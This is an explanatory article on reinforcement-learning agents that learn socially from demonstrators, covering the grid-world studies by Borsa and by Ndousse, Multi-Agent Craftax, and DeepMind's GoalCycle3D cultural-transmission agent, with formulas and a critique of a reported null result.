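# Training environments in which AI agents learn from human demonstrators

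## How an agent trained by reward can come to learn from others

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent usually faces its task alone, but in a smaller body of research it shares its world with a demonstrator, a person or another agent whose behavior shows how to do the task. The agent is rewarded only for its own success and isn't told to copy, so if it comes to watch the demonstrator, it does so because watching has helped it succeed. Learning that draws on observing or interacting with others is called social learning, while solo learning uses only the agent's own actions and their rewards.

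Some researchers want to train AI mainly on its own experience, which could produce skills that no person has demonstrated and also behavior that no person would have chosen. If an agent had learned to learn from people, they could change what it does after training by showing it something, without retraining it. This would be a channel for human guidance, meaning any way that people's behavior or words can still change what a trained agent does. It is an open question whether agents trained alongside demonstrators have such a channel, and whether it lasts.

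### An office robot and its bins

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that has to deal with the rubbish. At first, the robot doesn't know which waste goes in which bin in this office. It could find out by trial and error, or by watching where the staff throw things.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the office is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (where the robot stands, what it holds, how the bins work), the robot takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, say +1 for an item in the right bin and −1 for an item in the wrong one. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an episode is one complete run, perhaps a working day. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected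 return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the work described here the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections.

The robot can see the bins but not the sorting rule. This makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations leave out part of the state. Two offices can look identical from the doorway but require opposite actions, so a policy that uses only the current view must fail in one of them. A recurrent network helps by carrying forward an internal state that summarizes the robot's past observations, actions and rewards. The policy acts on both this summary and the current view, so what a cleaner did at nine o'clock can affect what the robot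 does at three.

Suppose the developers train the robot in thousands of offices, each with its own rule. A procedure for finding out the local rule earns reward across all of them, while no fixed assignment of rubbish to bins does. Learning such a procedure is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two nested loops: a slow outer loop changes the network across many tasks, and the fast inner loop it produces adapts to the task at hand. The survey's example is a robot chef that must cope with a new kitchen. It also notes that this setup is one large partially observable problem, in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the task. The office robot doesn't know which office it is in, and everything it observes is evidence about that, including its rewards and the people walking past.

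### Learning in the weights and learning in context

In-weights learning changes the network through training updates, while in-context learning happens through memory within an episode or a conversation, with the weights fixed. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses θ for the weights and φ for the agent's internal state. During in-context learning, θ is frozen and only φ changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) states the same condition more generally. The policy chooses actions given the current observation and a context, which may contain past rewards, feedback or demonstrations, and the context must carry evidence that changes later decisions. When that evidence is a newly seen demonstration and the agent copies it, the result is in-context imitation.

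This lets a member of staff teach the robot in the time it takes to throw away a battery. But the robot keeps what it learns only while the demonstration stays in its memory, and the lesson can go out of date. If someone swaps two bins overnight, yesterday's demonstration becomes misleading. Run and Ding treat this as the central difficulty of in-context learning in a changing world, since the agent must judge which parts of its context are still true.

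The kind of learning a network develops depends a good deal on its training data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified model with two predictors, one that memorizes the answer to each input and one that reads the answer off the examples in the context. The model uses whichever has the lower expected error. Frequent repetition of the same inputs favors memorizing, while a large variety of rare inputs favors using the context. With enough further training, even rare inputs recur often enough for memorizing to become as accurate, and in-context learning can fade. The researchers also found that fine-tuning a small Google language model to memorize certain data could weaken its in-context learning.

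Those were prediction tasks without a demonstrator, so extending the result to agents is an analogy, though a close one. A robot trained only in the same forty offices could store all forty bin plans in its weights and no longer need the staff. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the main Google DeepMind study on this subject, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) likewise say they varied their training tasks because an agent that can memorize a good route will later ignore an expert.

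### Three routes from human behavior into an agent

The most direct way to use human behavior is behavior cloning, in which developers record pairs of situations and human actions and train the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The standard form does not use the environment's reward, as the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes. Recordings can capture things that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026). But when the agent acts for itself, a slightly crooked grasp can put it in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it has little to go on and may make a larger mistake. If the office robot is trained on recordings of one office's staff, it learns only that office's sorting rule, and it needs new recordings and more training when it moves to another building.

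Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain what a person did, and developers can then train an agent on that reward. In principle, this transfers better than copying the person's movements, because the same goal can still apply in a different building where those movements would fail. However, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inference problem ill-posed, since several reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. Someone who always uses the left-hand bin may be sorting paper, or may just be saving steps. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) adds that both inverse reinforcement learning and direct copying nearly always need the expert's behavior expressed as states and actions of the learner's own body, or an explicit translation into them.

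Their alternative was to put the expert in the learner's environment without changing the reward. The learner observes the expert as part of its surroundings. It earns reward for completing the task, not for following the expert, and the expert doesn't try to teach. The learner may not need to infer the expert's goals either. In the simulations of *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simple social cues were enough for learners watching an expert to acquire flexible representations of their environment without inferring its goals.

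Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the proverb about teaching someone to fish to explain how social learning differs from imitation learning. A person who has learned how to acquire skills from others can pick up fishing, and hunting and swimming as well. Ndousse and colleagues also stress that the learner is free to stop following another agent. If following that agent brings little reward, the learner can learn to avoid doing so, which an agent trained only to copy cannot do. This freedom has a drawback for human guidance, because the learner can also abandon a good guide if it finds more reward elsewhere.

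There is a further catch, which is that the learner may never start. Ndousse and colleagues imagine a world where reward lies behind a locked door, and a novice watches an expert open it with a key but never gets through itself. A common training rule changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where R_t is the reward the novice collects from step t onward and the gradient term is the change that would make its action a_t more likely in state s_t. If the novice earns nothing in the episode, every R_t is zero and so is the sum. It has just witnessed the most useful event in its world, and its weights do not move. Either the novice must sometimes stumble on reward of its own, or the developers must add another training signal that makes the demonstration matter.

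### When watching pays

Watching others helps an agent most when finding the answer alone would take many attempts. Suppose the office has nine bins and only one takes batteries. If a robot tries the bins in random order and remembers which ones it has tried, it makes four mistakes on average before it finds the right one. It can avoid these mistakes by first watching a colleague throw away a dead battery. In GoalCycle3D, a simulated world that DeepMind built for its experiments, the agent must visit colored spheres in a hidden order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

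An agent gains nothing from watching others when there is nothing to find out. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the DeepMind team's study, argues that reinforcement learning cannot produce cultural transmission in a fully observed tabular setting where the demonstrator's behavior does not affect the reward. Cultural transmission here means acquiring behavior from another agent and still using it after that agent has gone. "Tabular" means that the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and never confuses two of them.

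The reasoning is short. Split the state into x, everything about the office that bears on the reward, and d, whatever the demonstrator is doing. By assumption the reward depends only on x and the robot's action a, and so does the way x changes. The value of an action, if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, satisfies

$$Q^*(x,d,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(x',d',a')\right],$$

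with primes marking the next step. Start from a guess of zero everywhere and apply the right-hand side over and over, a procedure that converges on the true values. At no point does d enter, so Q* cannot depend on it. If every bin carries a label that the robot can read, its colleagues' habits add nothing to what it already has.

If the labels are hidden, the argument fails at its first step, because the robot no longer observes all of x. The staff know the rule and act on it, so their movements carry information about it. Borsa and colleagues state this formally. If some function recovers the identity of the task from observations of the expert, then a learner that uses this function can do as well as one that knew the task from the start. The function usually needs memory, because the expert reveals the task before the learner can use that information. Facts that a demonstrator has and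 the learner lacks are called privileged information, and most experiments in this field depend on them. The simplest demonstrator is an expert bot, a scripted or pretrained program that has been given the solution by its developers.

DeepMind's setting departs from the assumptions in a second way. A 3D world has far too many states for a table, so the network must treat similar states alike, and this alone might make a demonstrator useful. Borsa and colleagues' results suggest that hidden information matters more, at least in small worlds. In their experiment, neural network learners had a view of an entire two-room maze with a goal in one of its eight corners. When the goal was visible, learners with and without an expert reached the same final performance, but when it was hidden, the learner that shared the maze with an expert needed clearly fewer steps than the lone one.

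Borsa and colleagues also prove that adding an expert cannot lower the best achievable score, because the learner can always ignore the expert. But training may not find the best policy, and the proof does not show that this policy involves the expert at all. An agent has an incentive to watch people only while they know something it cannot learn more easily by itself.

### Measuring what the demonstrator contributed

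A high score near an expert proves little, since the agent might have done equally well alone. The DeepMind team therefore runs the same trained agent under three conditions. A_full is its score with the expert present for the whole episode, A_solo its score with no expert, and A_half its score when the expert disappears halfway through. This hiding of the demonstrator is expert dropout, which the team also uses in training to make remembering worthwhile. With E as the expert's own score, the cultural transmission score (CT) is the average of two gains over solo performance, each taken as a share of E:

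$$CT = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{2}, \qquad G_1 = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}, \qquad G_2 = \frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

G_1 measures how much the agent gains from the expert's presence, and G_2 measures how much of that gain remains after the expert leaves. An agent that makes no use of the expert scores the same in all three conditions, so both differences and CT are 0. An agent that only follows matches the expert while it is present and scores nothing alone. If the expert leaves halfway, this agent scores about half of E, so its CT is about ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that follows the expert and then continues from memory scores about E in both conditions with an expert, so its CT is about 1.

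| Agent | A_solo | A_full | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, at any level of skill s | s | s | s | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 0 | E | 0.5E | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 0 | E | E | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly (invented values) | 0 | 0.8E | 0.7E | 0.75 |

As the last row shows and the team acknowledges, a middling CT can come from perfect following without memory or from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. A CT of 0 is also ambiguous, because it fits both a helpless agent and one that no longer needs its teacher. For evaluation, the team computes CT on tasks kept out of training, since otherwise a route stored in the weights could be mistaken for one learned during the episode. Ye and colleagues instead use the formula to compare agents trained under each of the three conditions, so their score reflects both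 how an expert's presence affects training and what an agent learns within an episode.

### What lasting guidance would require

People can keep guiding such an agent only if it starts attending to them and continues to do so. The locked-door example shows that reward does not guarantee that it will start, and an agent that does may later stop. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent on a simple, fixed range of tasks, its CT during training rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back toward 0 while its score kept rising. The agent had successfully learned to find the answer by experiment, but the expert no longer influenced it.

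An agent that keeps attending to the demonstrator should still be able to reject bad guidance. When a demonstrator showed the DeepMind agent a wrong route, the agent kept repeating it after the demonstrator had gone. It lacked selective social learning, the ability to decide whom to copy, when to copy and when to explore alone.

It also matters what the agent learns from a person. After watching someone throw away a battery, the office robot might remember "go to the third bin from the door" or "batteries go in the red bin", and its behavior would not show which until the bins were moved. Bhoopchand and colleagues leave open whether their agent memorized a path through space or the order of the goals.

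## Learning to follow experts in grid worlds, and a later null result

Agents rewarded only for their own success have learned to follow an expert in small grid worlds, where they move one square at a time across a map. In one of these worlds, ordinary training failed, and the agents learned to follow the expert only after the researchers added a second training signal. A later team tried that signal in a much larger survival game, where the experts made no measurable difference. However, the learners had little to gain from copying and may rarely have seen an expert.

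### Following an expert through a maze

In the mazes that Borsa and colleagues built, each episode's goal was in one of the corners, and the expert was a bot that had access to the goal's location and went to it. Each time it arrived, the bot reappeared at a random spot and went to the goal again, so the learner had several chances to see where it was heading.

The researchers enlarged the maze from two rooms to three and then four, carrying the trained network over each time. A learner that can't see the goal must search more corners with every added room, so an expert becomes more useful. In the four-room maze, a learner that had no expert and couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to reach it at all. The learner with an expert completed the task almost from the moment it entered the new maze.

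These learners could see the whole map. In a second set of experiments, the learner saw only a window about the size of one room, so it had to keep up with the expert to benefit from it. The expert made no difference in a single room, presumably because checking four corners is quick, but began to help in two rooms. In the larger mazes, learners with an expert matched or slightly beat lone learners that could see the goal when it was in their window, because the expert's path showed roughly where the goal was before it came into view.

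The agent learned to find the expert, get close to it and follow it to the goal. When Borsa and colleagues put the trained agent into a nine-room maze it had never visited, it reached new goals by following the expert, with no further training. Without the expert, it went to a goal if it could see one, and otherwise waited in its starting room for the expert to appear. It had followed the expert through such rooms many times without retaining their layout, because following did not require it to.

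To break this dependence, the researchers hid the expert with a probability that rose during training, from 0.25 to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, then to 0.75 and finally to 1. By the end, the agent could solve the maze alone. A developer would want this from a finished product, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to keep guiding the agent. Once the expert never appears, no reward depends on responding to it, and further training may erase the habit. Borsa and colleagues did not report whether the agent would still follow an expert that came back.

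The learner could also use an expert without copying it. When the researchers gave it four diagonal moves that the expert lacked, it used them more than half the time. In another test, the agents shared a world with two fruits that only the expert could tell apart. One gave the learner +1 and the expert −1, and the other did the reverse. A learner with memory watched where the expert was going and took the other fruit.

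In a variant of this test, neither agent could tell the fruits apart, but the demonstrator briefly changed color after eating, which showed whether it had found the good one. The learner learned to wait while the demonstrator took the risk, and then went directly to the right fruit. So a demonstrator can be informative even when it has different aims or no special knowledge. What the learner did with the information depended on its own reward. When the expert had opposite interests, it still revealed the good fruit, and the learner used this against it.

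Borsa and colleagues also tried a physics simulation in which a four-legged learner shared a small maze with a teacher. This learner found the goal earlier in training than a learner training alone, but its progress later slowed, perhaps because it and the teacher kept bumping into each other. With the teacher removed, both learners eventually performed equally well.

### Experts that start out as ignorant as the learner

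The maze expert was worth following because it had privileged information about the goal. Ndousse and colleagues asked whether an expert could be worth following for its skill alone. Their experts had already learned the task by reinforcement learning, but at the start of each episode they knew no more than the novice about that episode's solution.

The task, called Goal Cycle, takes place on a 13 × 13 grid with three identical goal tiles and a hidden order for visiting them. The first tile an agent enters always pays +1. After that, each correct tile pays +1 and each wrong one costs 1.5. From any tile there are two others to choose from, so a blind guess is worth on average

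$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.5) = -0.25.$$

Three tiles can be visited in only two cyclic orders, so an agent that remembers how its first guess turned out knows the correct order and can collect reward for the rest of the episode. Until an agent learns to do this, its safest policy is to touch one tile and stop.

Agents turned from red to blue as they earned reward and went back to red after a mistake, so the novice could see which other agents were doing well. The color cue did not help novices trained in the ordinary way. In every run they settled on touching one tile and stopping, even with experts circling the tiles in front of them.

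The failure resembles the one at the locked door, except that in Goal Cycle the novice does get some reward. Its only dependable reward comes from the first tile, regardless of what the experts do, so training reinforces stopping there. To learn that following experts brings reward, the novice would have to follow one to a second tile often enough for the reward to change its behavior, but it learns to avoid second tiles before that happens.

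### Learning to predict the next view

Ndousse and colleagues added a second training signal, called an auxiliary loss because it supplements the main objective. Extra layers in the novice's network take its internal summary of the current situation, together with the action it has just chosen, and predict what it will see next. The loss is the average size of the prediction error,

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}\right|,$$

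where s_{t+1} is the next image, ŝ_{t+1} is the prediction and T is the number of steps. The researchers add this to the usual reinforcement-learning losses with a weight of 3. The prediction layers and the policy share most of the network, so a change that improves prediction also alters the information available for choosing actions.

When the expert opens the locked door, the novice still receives zero reward, but its prediction is probably wrong because it has rarely seen a door open. The error produces a gradient that changes the weights. To predict better, the network must represent what keys do to doors and where the expert is likely to go, because the expert is part of the image, although nothing labels it as another agent. The prediction loss makes the expert's movements easier for the policy to use, and the novice's own reward still determines how it uses them.

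In Goal Cycle, novices trained with this combination alongside skilled experts outscored the experts in most of the five training runs, though novices in some other runs failed to learn. The prediction loss was not enough by itself, since novices trained with it but without experts never got past the first tile. Ndousse and colleagues also tried a loss that only required the network to reconstruct the current image. This helped novices that had experts to watch, but less than prediction did, so part of the benefit came from learning to represent the scene.

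The novices outscored the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles, then following it once it had found the correct order. They collected the reward and avoided any penalties the expert incurred for its mistakes.

The novices came to rely on experts only when wrong tiles carried a penalty. When the researchers removed it, the novices learned to explore by themselves. The experts' skill mattered too. With mediocre experts, novices still did better than they would have alone, but they ended up outperforming the experts in only one run in five.

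### New worlds, and time without experts

Ndousse and colleagues then moved their agents, without further training, into three new worlds that had their own experts. One was Goal Cycle with four tiles, which allow six cycles instead of the two possible with three tiles. The others were a set of four rooms and a larger maze, each with a single goal behind walls. Agents trained alone did badly. Agents trained by behavior cloning did worse in all three worlds than the three-tile experts they had copied. Those experts also did poorly in the new worlds, and in the four-tile world they kept entering wrong tiles and got large negative scores.

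The novices that had learned to follow experts did better than the original experts in both the four-tile world and the maze. They had new experts to follow, which is the advantage social learning is supposed to provide. In the maze they also coped with two extra agents that moved at random, so they were not just following whoever was nearby.

The transfer was still modest, because all the worlds were grids in which the agent had to reach goal tiles, so following the right agent was a good policy in each. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* points out that neither these agents nor those of Borsa and colleagues could recall a demonstration later in the same episode, once the expert had left.

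Social training could also make a novice worse at working alone. Partway through training, one novice could solve the three-tile task by itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to rely on the experts, and its solo score fell. It followed experts when they were present and didn't explore when they were absent, which is a cautious policy when exploring can lose a lot of reward.

The researchers then changed this agent's training to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts. It kept its solo skill and still used experts when they were available, including in the four-tile world. It also scored higher alone than agents that had only trained alone, but those agents were a weak baseline because they never got past the first tile. The result comes from a single training run.

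For human guidance, this mixture looks more promising than hiding the expert more and more often until it never appears. Experts remained in a quarter of the episodes, so following them still earned reward, even though the agent could also work alone.

How well a learner copes with losing its expert also depends on what else it has learned. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners spent ten episodes with an expert on a 10 × 10 grid and then ten without one. The researchers gave one group a tendency to move toward the expert. Some learners in this group stored only the value of each action in each place. After the expert left, they did worse than similar learners that had always been alone, probably because they knew little beyond the expert's usual routes. Others also learned where each action led, so they could plan new routes,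 and they continued to improve. Because the tendency to copy was built in, the simulations don't show how copying arises.

### Multi-Agent Craftax

Ye and colleagues studied the same question in a more complex environment, Multi-Agent Craftax. It puts several players into Craftax-Classic, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Craftax*. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fend off zombies. There are 22 achievements, such as eating a cow or making an iron pickaxe, and each gives a reward of +1 the first time a player completes it in an episode. Some achievements depend on others. For instance, a player needs wood to build a crafting table and a table to make a pickaxe.

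The researchers first trained experts, then froze them and put them into a world with a new learner, which trained within a budget of 100 million steps. In one condition the learner could see the experts throughout. In another it could see them only for the first 50 steps of each episode. In the solo condition the experts were still there, acting as usual, but invisible to the learner. The team also tried a version of Ndousse and colleagues' prediction loss. The learners averaged these numbers of achievements per episode:

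| What the learner could see in training | Without prediction loss | With prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| No experts (solo) | 15.44 ± 1.28 | not reported |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84 ± 1.78. CT, the average of the two gains over solo performance as a share of the expert's score, is therefore

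$$CT_{\text{without}} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(14.44-15.44)+(14.68-15.44)}{15.84} \approx -0.056$$

without the prediction loss, and

$$CT_{\text{with}} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(15.44-15.44)+(15.12-15.44)}{15.84} \approx -0.010$$

with it. Ye and colleagues swap the two labels in the caption of their table, but their main text gives the same values as this calculation. They report uncertainties of about ±0.08 on both, so neither differs clearly from zero. They conclude that the agents had little ability to acquire skills from experts, and that the field needs better social learning algorithms.

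### Why the experts may have made no difference

The scores do show that seeing these experts gave the learners no large advantage. They are much weaker evidence that agents in such a world cannot learn from experts, because the experiment had almost no room to detect it. The experts were only 0.40 achievements ahead of the solo learner. Had the learners copied them perfectly and remembered everything, CT would have been

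$$\frac{15.84-15.44}{15.84} \approx 0.025,$$

which is less than a third of the reported uncertainty. Only learners that clearly outdid their experts, as some did in Goal Cycle, could have produced a visible effect.

A stronger expert was possible. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, ten times as long, and it reached about 90% of the maximum reward. Ye and colleagues note that this agent completed around 90% of the achievements, or roughly 19.8 of the 22. A learner that matched it in both conditions would have had a CT of about 0.22, well outside the error bars.

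The full version of Craftax, which has nine floors and many more creatures, would give agents still more to learn. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) adapted it for several players in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, a separate benchmark with the same name. Agents trained with a standard multi-agent method earned less than 15% of the available reward. The researchers did not test learning from experts, but people could serve as the demonstrators, since one of Craftax's designers completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of play.

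A second difficulty is that each row of Ye and colleagues' table describes a separately trained agent, whereas the DeepMind team tests one agent with and without an expert. Comparing separate agents can miss even complete dependence on the expert. For example, a learner might score 15 beside an expert and 5 when the expert is invisible. DeepMind's test would show a large effect, but Ye and colleagues' formula would compare the 15 with the 15.44 of another agent that had learned to manage alone, and would show no effect.

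The comparison between the two columns is also uneven. The only solo score comes from an agent without the prediction loss, so the second CT mixes the effect of seeing experts with any harm from the loss itself. The loss probably did some harm, because when Ye and colleagues trained four beginners together, adding it made them worse at almost every achievement.

The loss also differed slightly from the one that had worked in Goal Cycle. Ndousse and colleagues' novices predicted their whole next view, but this hurt performance in Craftax, so the learners in the expert experiments predicted only the other players. Their predictions seem to have been sensible. In one example, an agent about to step left correctly predicted that its neighbor would appear further to the right.

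But an agent can predict its neighbors' movements only while it can see them. A player in Craftax-Classic sees 7 × 9 squares of a 64 × 64 map, so two players placed at random would see each other about one time in 65. In Goal Cycle, a novice saw 7 × 7 squares of a 13 × 13 grid, more than a quarter of its world. Ye and colleagues found that agents learning together in Craftax did not stay close unless they had a reason to, and they suspect that this is why the prediction loss failed. The agents they measured were beginners, so the finding is only indirect evidence about agents that learned alongside experts.

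They also tried rewarding agents for staying within sight of each other. This kept the agents closer together, but they earned less reward from the game itself, perhaps because a group explores less ground and competes for the same trees and cows. Staying near another agent reduces a learner's game reward, and the learner benefits only if it can already get something useful from watching. It may therefore never spend enough time near an expert to discover that watching helps.

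The game itself may give agents another reason to ignore experts. The recipes are the same in every episode, so a learner can store them in its weights. The map changes, but the experts had no privileged information about it and could only reveal what they had found. Trying things out also carries little penalty. Zombies and lava are dangerous, but Matthews and colleagues explain that attempting an action without the right materials, such as making a pickaxe, only wastes a step. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, an agent lost 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Agents there did not come to rely on experts when mistakes had no penalty, so the same may be true here.

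### Using another agent's crafting table

Agents in Multi-Agent Craftax did benefit from one another in a different way. Ye and colleagues trained four beginners together, without experts, and recorded who had built each crafting table. When an agent used a table, it had built that table itself less than 10% of the time. Choosing among the four builders at random would have made this 25%.

This makes sense because agents are rewarded only for the first table they build, and an agent that finds one already standing can save its wood and go on to the next tool. Agents that trained in a group had about the same overall score as agents that trained alone, but were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the shared tools.

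An agent can use a table without having seen anyone build it, so the researchers left the invisible experts in the solo condition. This let every learner use the experts' tables, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of watching. As a result, the solo score of 15.44 may include some help from the experts. People could similarly help an agent by leaving tools where it will need them, which would change what the agent does without requiring it to learn anything from those people.

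## How DeepMind trained an agent to copy in a 3D world

The DeepMind team trained an agent that, unlike the grid-world agents, could remember a demonstration. It learned to follow a demonstrator around a 3D landscape and then repeat the route alone, without updating its weights. The training method combines five fairly simple components, including a curriculum that keeps the tasks hard enough that the agent still needs the demonstrator.

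### The GoalCycle3D world

GoalCycle3D is a three-dimensional game similar to Goal Cycle, the grid game that Ndousse and colleagues designed. A program generates each world randomly. The worlds are square, 16 to 37 meters on a side, with bumpy ground, obstacles and a few colored spheres. The agent has to walk around some obstacles, jump over others and occasionally crouch under one. Obstacles also block its view, so it can lose sight of the spheres and the demonstrator.

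Bhoopchand and colleagues reward the agent for entering the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, which changes from episode to episode. The agent always gets +1 for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gets +1 for each sphere that continues the order and loses a point for each wrong one. After a mistake, it carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The agent can follow the order in either direction.

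An agent could gain points by repeating only part of the loop, but it would score higher if it knew the full order. If it visited four of five spheres and skipped the last, it would gain three points and lose one on every lap. A bot that did this in a 32-meter world scored 12.6 on average, while a bot that completed the full loop scored 23.5.

The agent senses its surroundings with a simulated LIDAR that sends out a 14 × 14 grid of rays. Each ray returns the type and distance of the object it hits and, if the object is a sphere, its color. The agent also receives its own reward from the previous step. It gets no direct information about the demonstrator's actions or observations. To copy the demonstrator, it has to work out from another body's movements which of its own movements would have the same result. Imitation researchers call this the correspondence problem.

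The experts in Goal Cycle changed color as they earned reward, but the LIDAR readings in GoalCycle3D don't show how well the demonstrator is doing. The agent can judge the demonstrator only by following it and seeing what happens.

### The odds of guessing the order

There are n! ways to list n spheres. Each loop appears n times among these lists, because a loop can start at any of its spheres, and this leaves (n − 1)! different loops. Two of them pay, namely the chosen order and its reverse. A random guess at the whole order is therefore right with probability

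$$P = \frac{2}{(n-1)!}.$$

For four spheres this is 2/6, or 1 in 3. For five it is 2/24, or 1 in 12, and for six it is 1 in 60.

The same figure comes from following the agent step by step. With five spheres, the one it enters first has two neighbors in the loop, so a random choice among the other four is right half the time. Now the direction is fixed. Of the three spheres it has not yet visited only one comes next, and then one of two, after which there is no choice left:

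$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

Wandering between spheres at random loses points. The first guess after a fresh start breaks even on average, since it is as likely to gain a point as to lose one. After a correct guess, however, only one of the four other spheres continues the order, so another random choice is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-1) = -0.5.$$

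In its announcement of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind warns that naive exploration "incurs a large penalty". An agent at the start of training has no better method, so it has good reason to avoid the spheres altogether.

### A memory, and a bot that knows the order

The team named its recipe MEDAL-ADR, after memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomization. Underneath is a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimization. For a given situation s, it samples 100 possible actions, estimates the value Q of each one and assigns the weights

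$$q_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)}{\eta}\right),$$

where η controls how strongly the weights favor the best actions. It then makes the highly weighted actions more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. Nothing here refers to other agents. If copying emerges, it has to come from the other ingredients.

The memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that learns what to store and what to discard at each step. It outputs 512 numbers, which the team calls the agent's belief. The agent needs a memory because the demonstrator reveals the order one sphere at a time and may be out of sight when the agent has to choose. Each episode has 1,800 steps, and the team trains the agent on stretches of 800, so it can learn to link an action to something it saw up to 800 steps earlier.

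During training, the demonstrator is an expert bot that has the correct order of the spheres and navigates using the game engine's own software. It is reliable, but its rules do not guarantee the shortest path between two spheres. The bot offers a way around the exploration problem, because an agent that happens to follow it will enter several spheres in the right order and collect a point for each, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

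### Hiding the bot

Expert dropout gives the agent a reason to remember the order instead of just staying close to the bot. At every step of a training episode, the simulation switches the bot between visible and hidden with a small probability p.

When the main training run began, p was 20/1,800, so the bot vanished or reappeared about 20 times per episode, and each spell lasted 90 steps on average. At the lowest value the team allowed, 2/1,800, there were only about two switches per episode, so the agent might have to act alone for about 900 steps. In both cases the bot was hidden about half the time, and an agent that could only follow would lose the reward available in those periods.

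Borsa and colleagues had also hidden their expert during training, but for whole episodes, which taught their agent to solve a maze without help. Dropout within an episode instead favors an agent that remembers the demonstration and uses it after the bot disappears. The order changes each episode, so the agent can't store it in its weights, but the order the bot showed a minute ago still applies.

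### A training signal for noticing the bot

To the untrained network, the bot is one more object that some of the LIDAR rays hit. The attention loss gives the network a reason to represent it separately. A small additional network takes the agent's belief and its current action and predicts where the bot is relative to the agent. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the truth, added up over three coordinates:

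$$L_{\text{att}} = |x-\hat{x}| + |y-\hat{y}| + |z-\hat{z}|.$$

The loss is zero while the bot is hidden. The true coordinates come from a sensor that the team uses only to calculate this loss. The agent never receives the sensor's readings, so it doesn't need the sensor after training.

"Attention" has its everyday meaning here, and does not refer to the mechanism in language models. The loss serves the same purpose as the prediction loss in Goal Cycle, but its target is the bot's position instead of the whole next view. In a 3D world, one step changes the view very little, so the team tried predicting the bot's position at various times further into the past and future, and found that predicting its present position worked best. Giving the loss more weight made the agent more attentive to the bot, and the team settled on ten times the weight of the main objective.

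This ingredient complicates the claim, in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, that an agent can learn cultural transmission "purely from individual reward". The developers decided in advance that the bot mattered, and they used information unavailable to the agent to encourage the network to track it. The agent still gets no reward for copying the bot or staying close to it, and it could predict the bot's position perfectly and then ignore it.

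### A curriculum that depends on CT

Automatic domain randomization comes from OpenAI's work on a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. For every new task, the training program draws a value for each feature from that feature's range. The ranges start narrow and widen as the agent improves.

In the DeepMind version, the features include the size of the world, the bumpiness of the ground, the density of both kinds of obstacle, the speed of the bot and the probability p that it appears or disappears. Every ten minutes the program draws new values, which is enough time for 30 to 50 episodes. In some draws, it sets one feature to the edge of its current range. It then runs the three test episodes needed to calculate CT. If φ is the upper limit of the range and Δ a fixed step, the program applies the rule

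$$\phi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi + \Delta & \text{if average CT} > 0.85,\\ \phi - \Delta & \text{if average CT} < 0.75,\\ \phi & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and moves the lower limit in the opposite direction.

Following perfectly without memory gives a CT of only about 0.75, so the agent also needs memory to pass the upper threshold and reach harder tasks.

OpenAI's original method adjusted the tasks according to the agent's score. That score would be misleading in GoalCycle3D, because spheres are further apart in a large world and even a perfect player visits fewer of them. CT divides by the expert's own score, so world size affects it much less.

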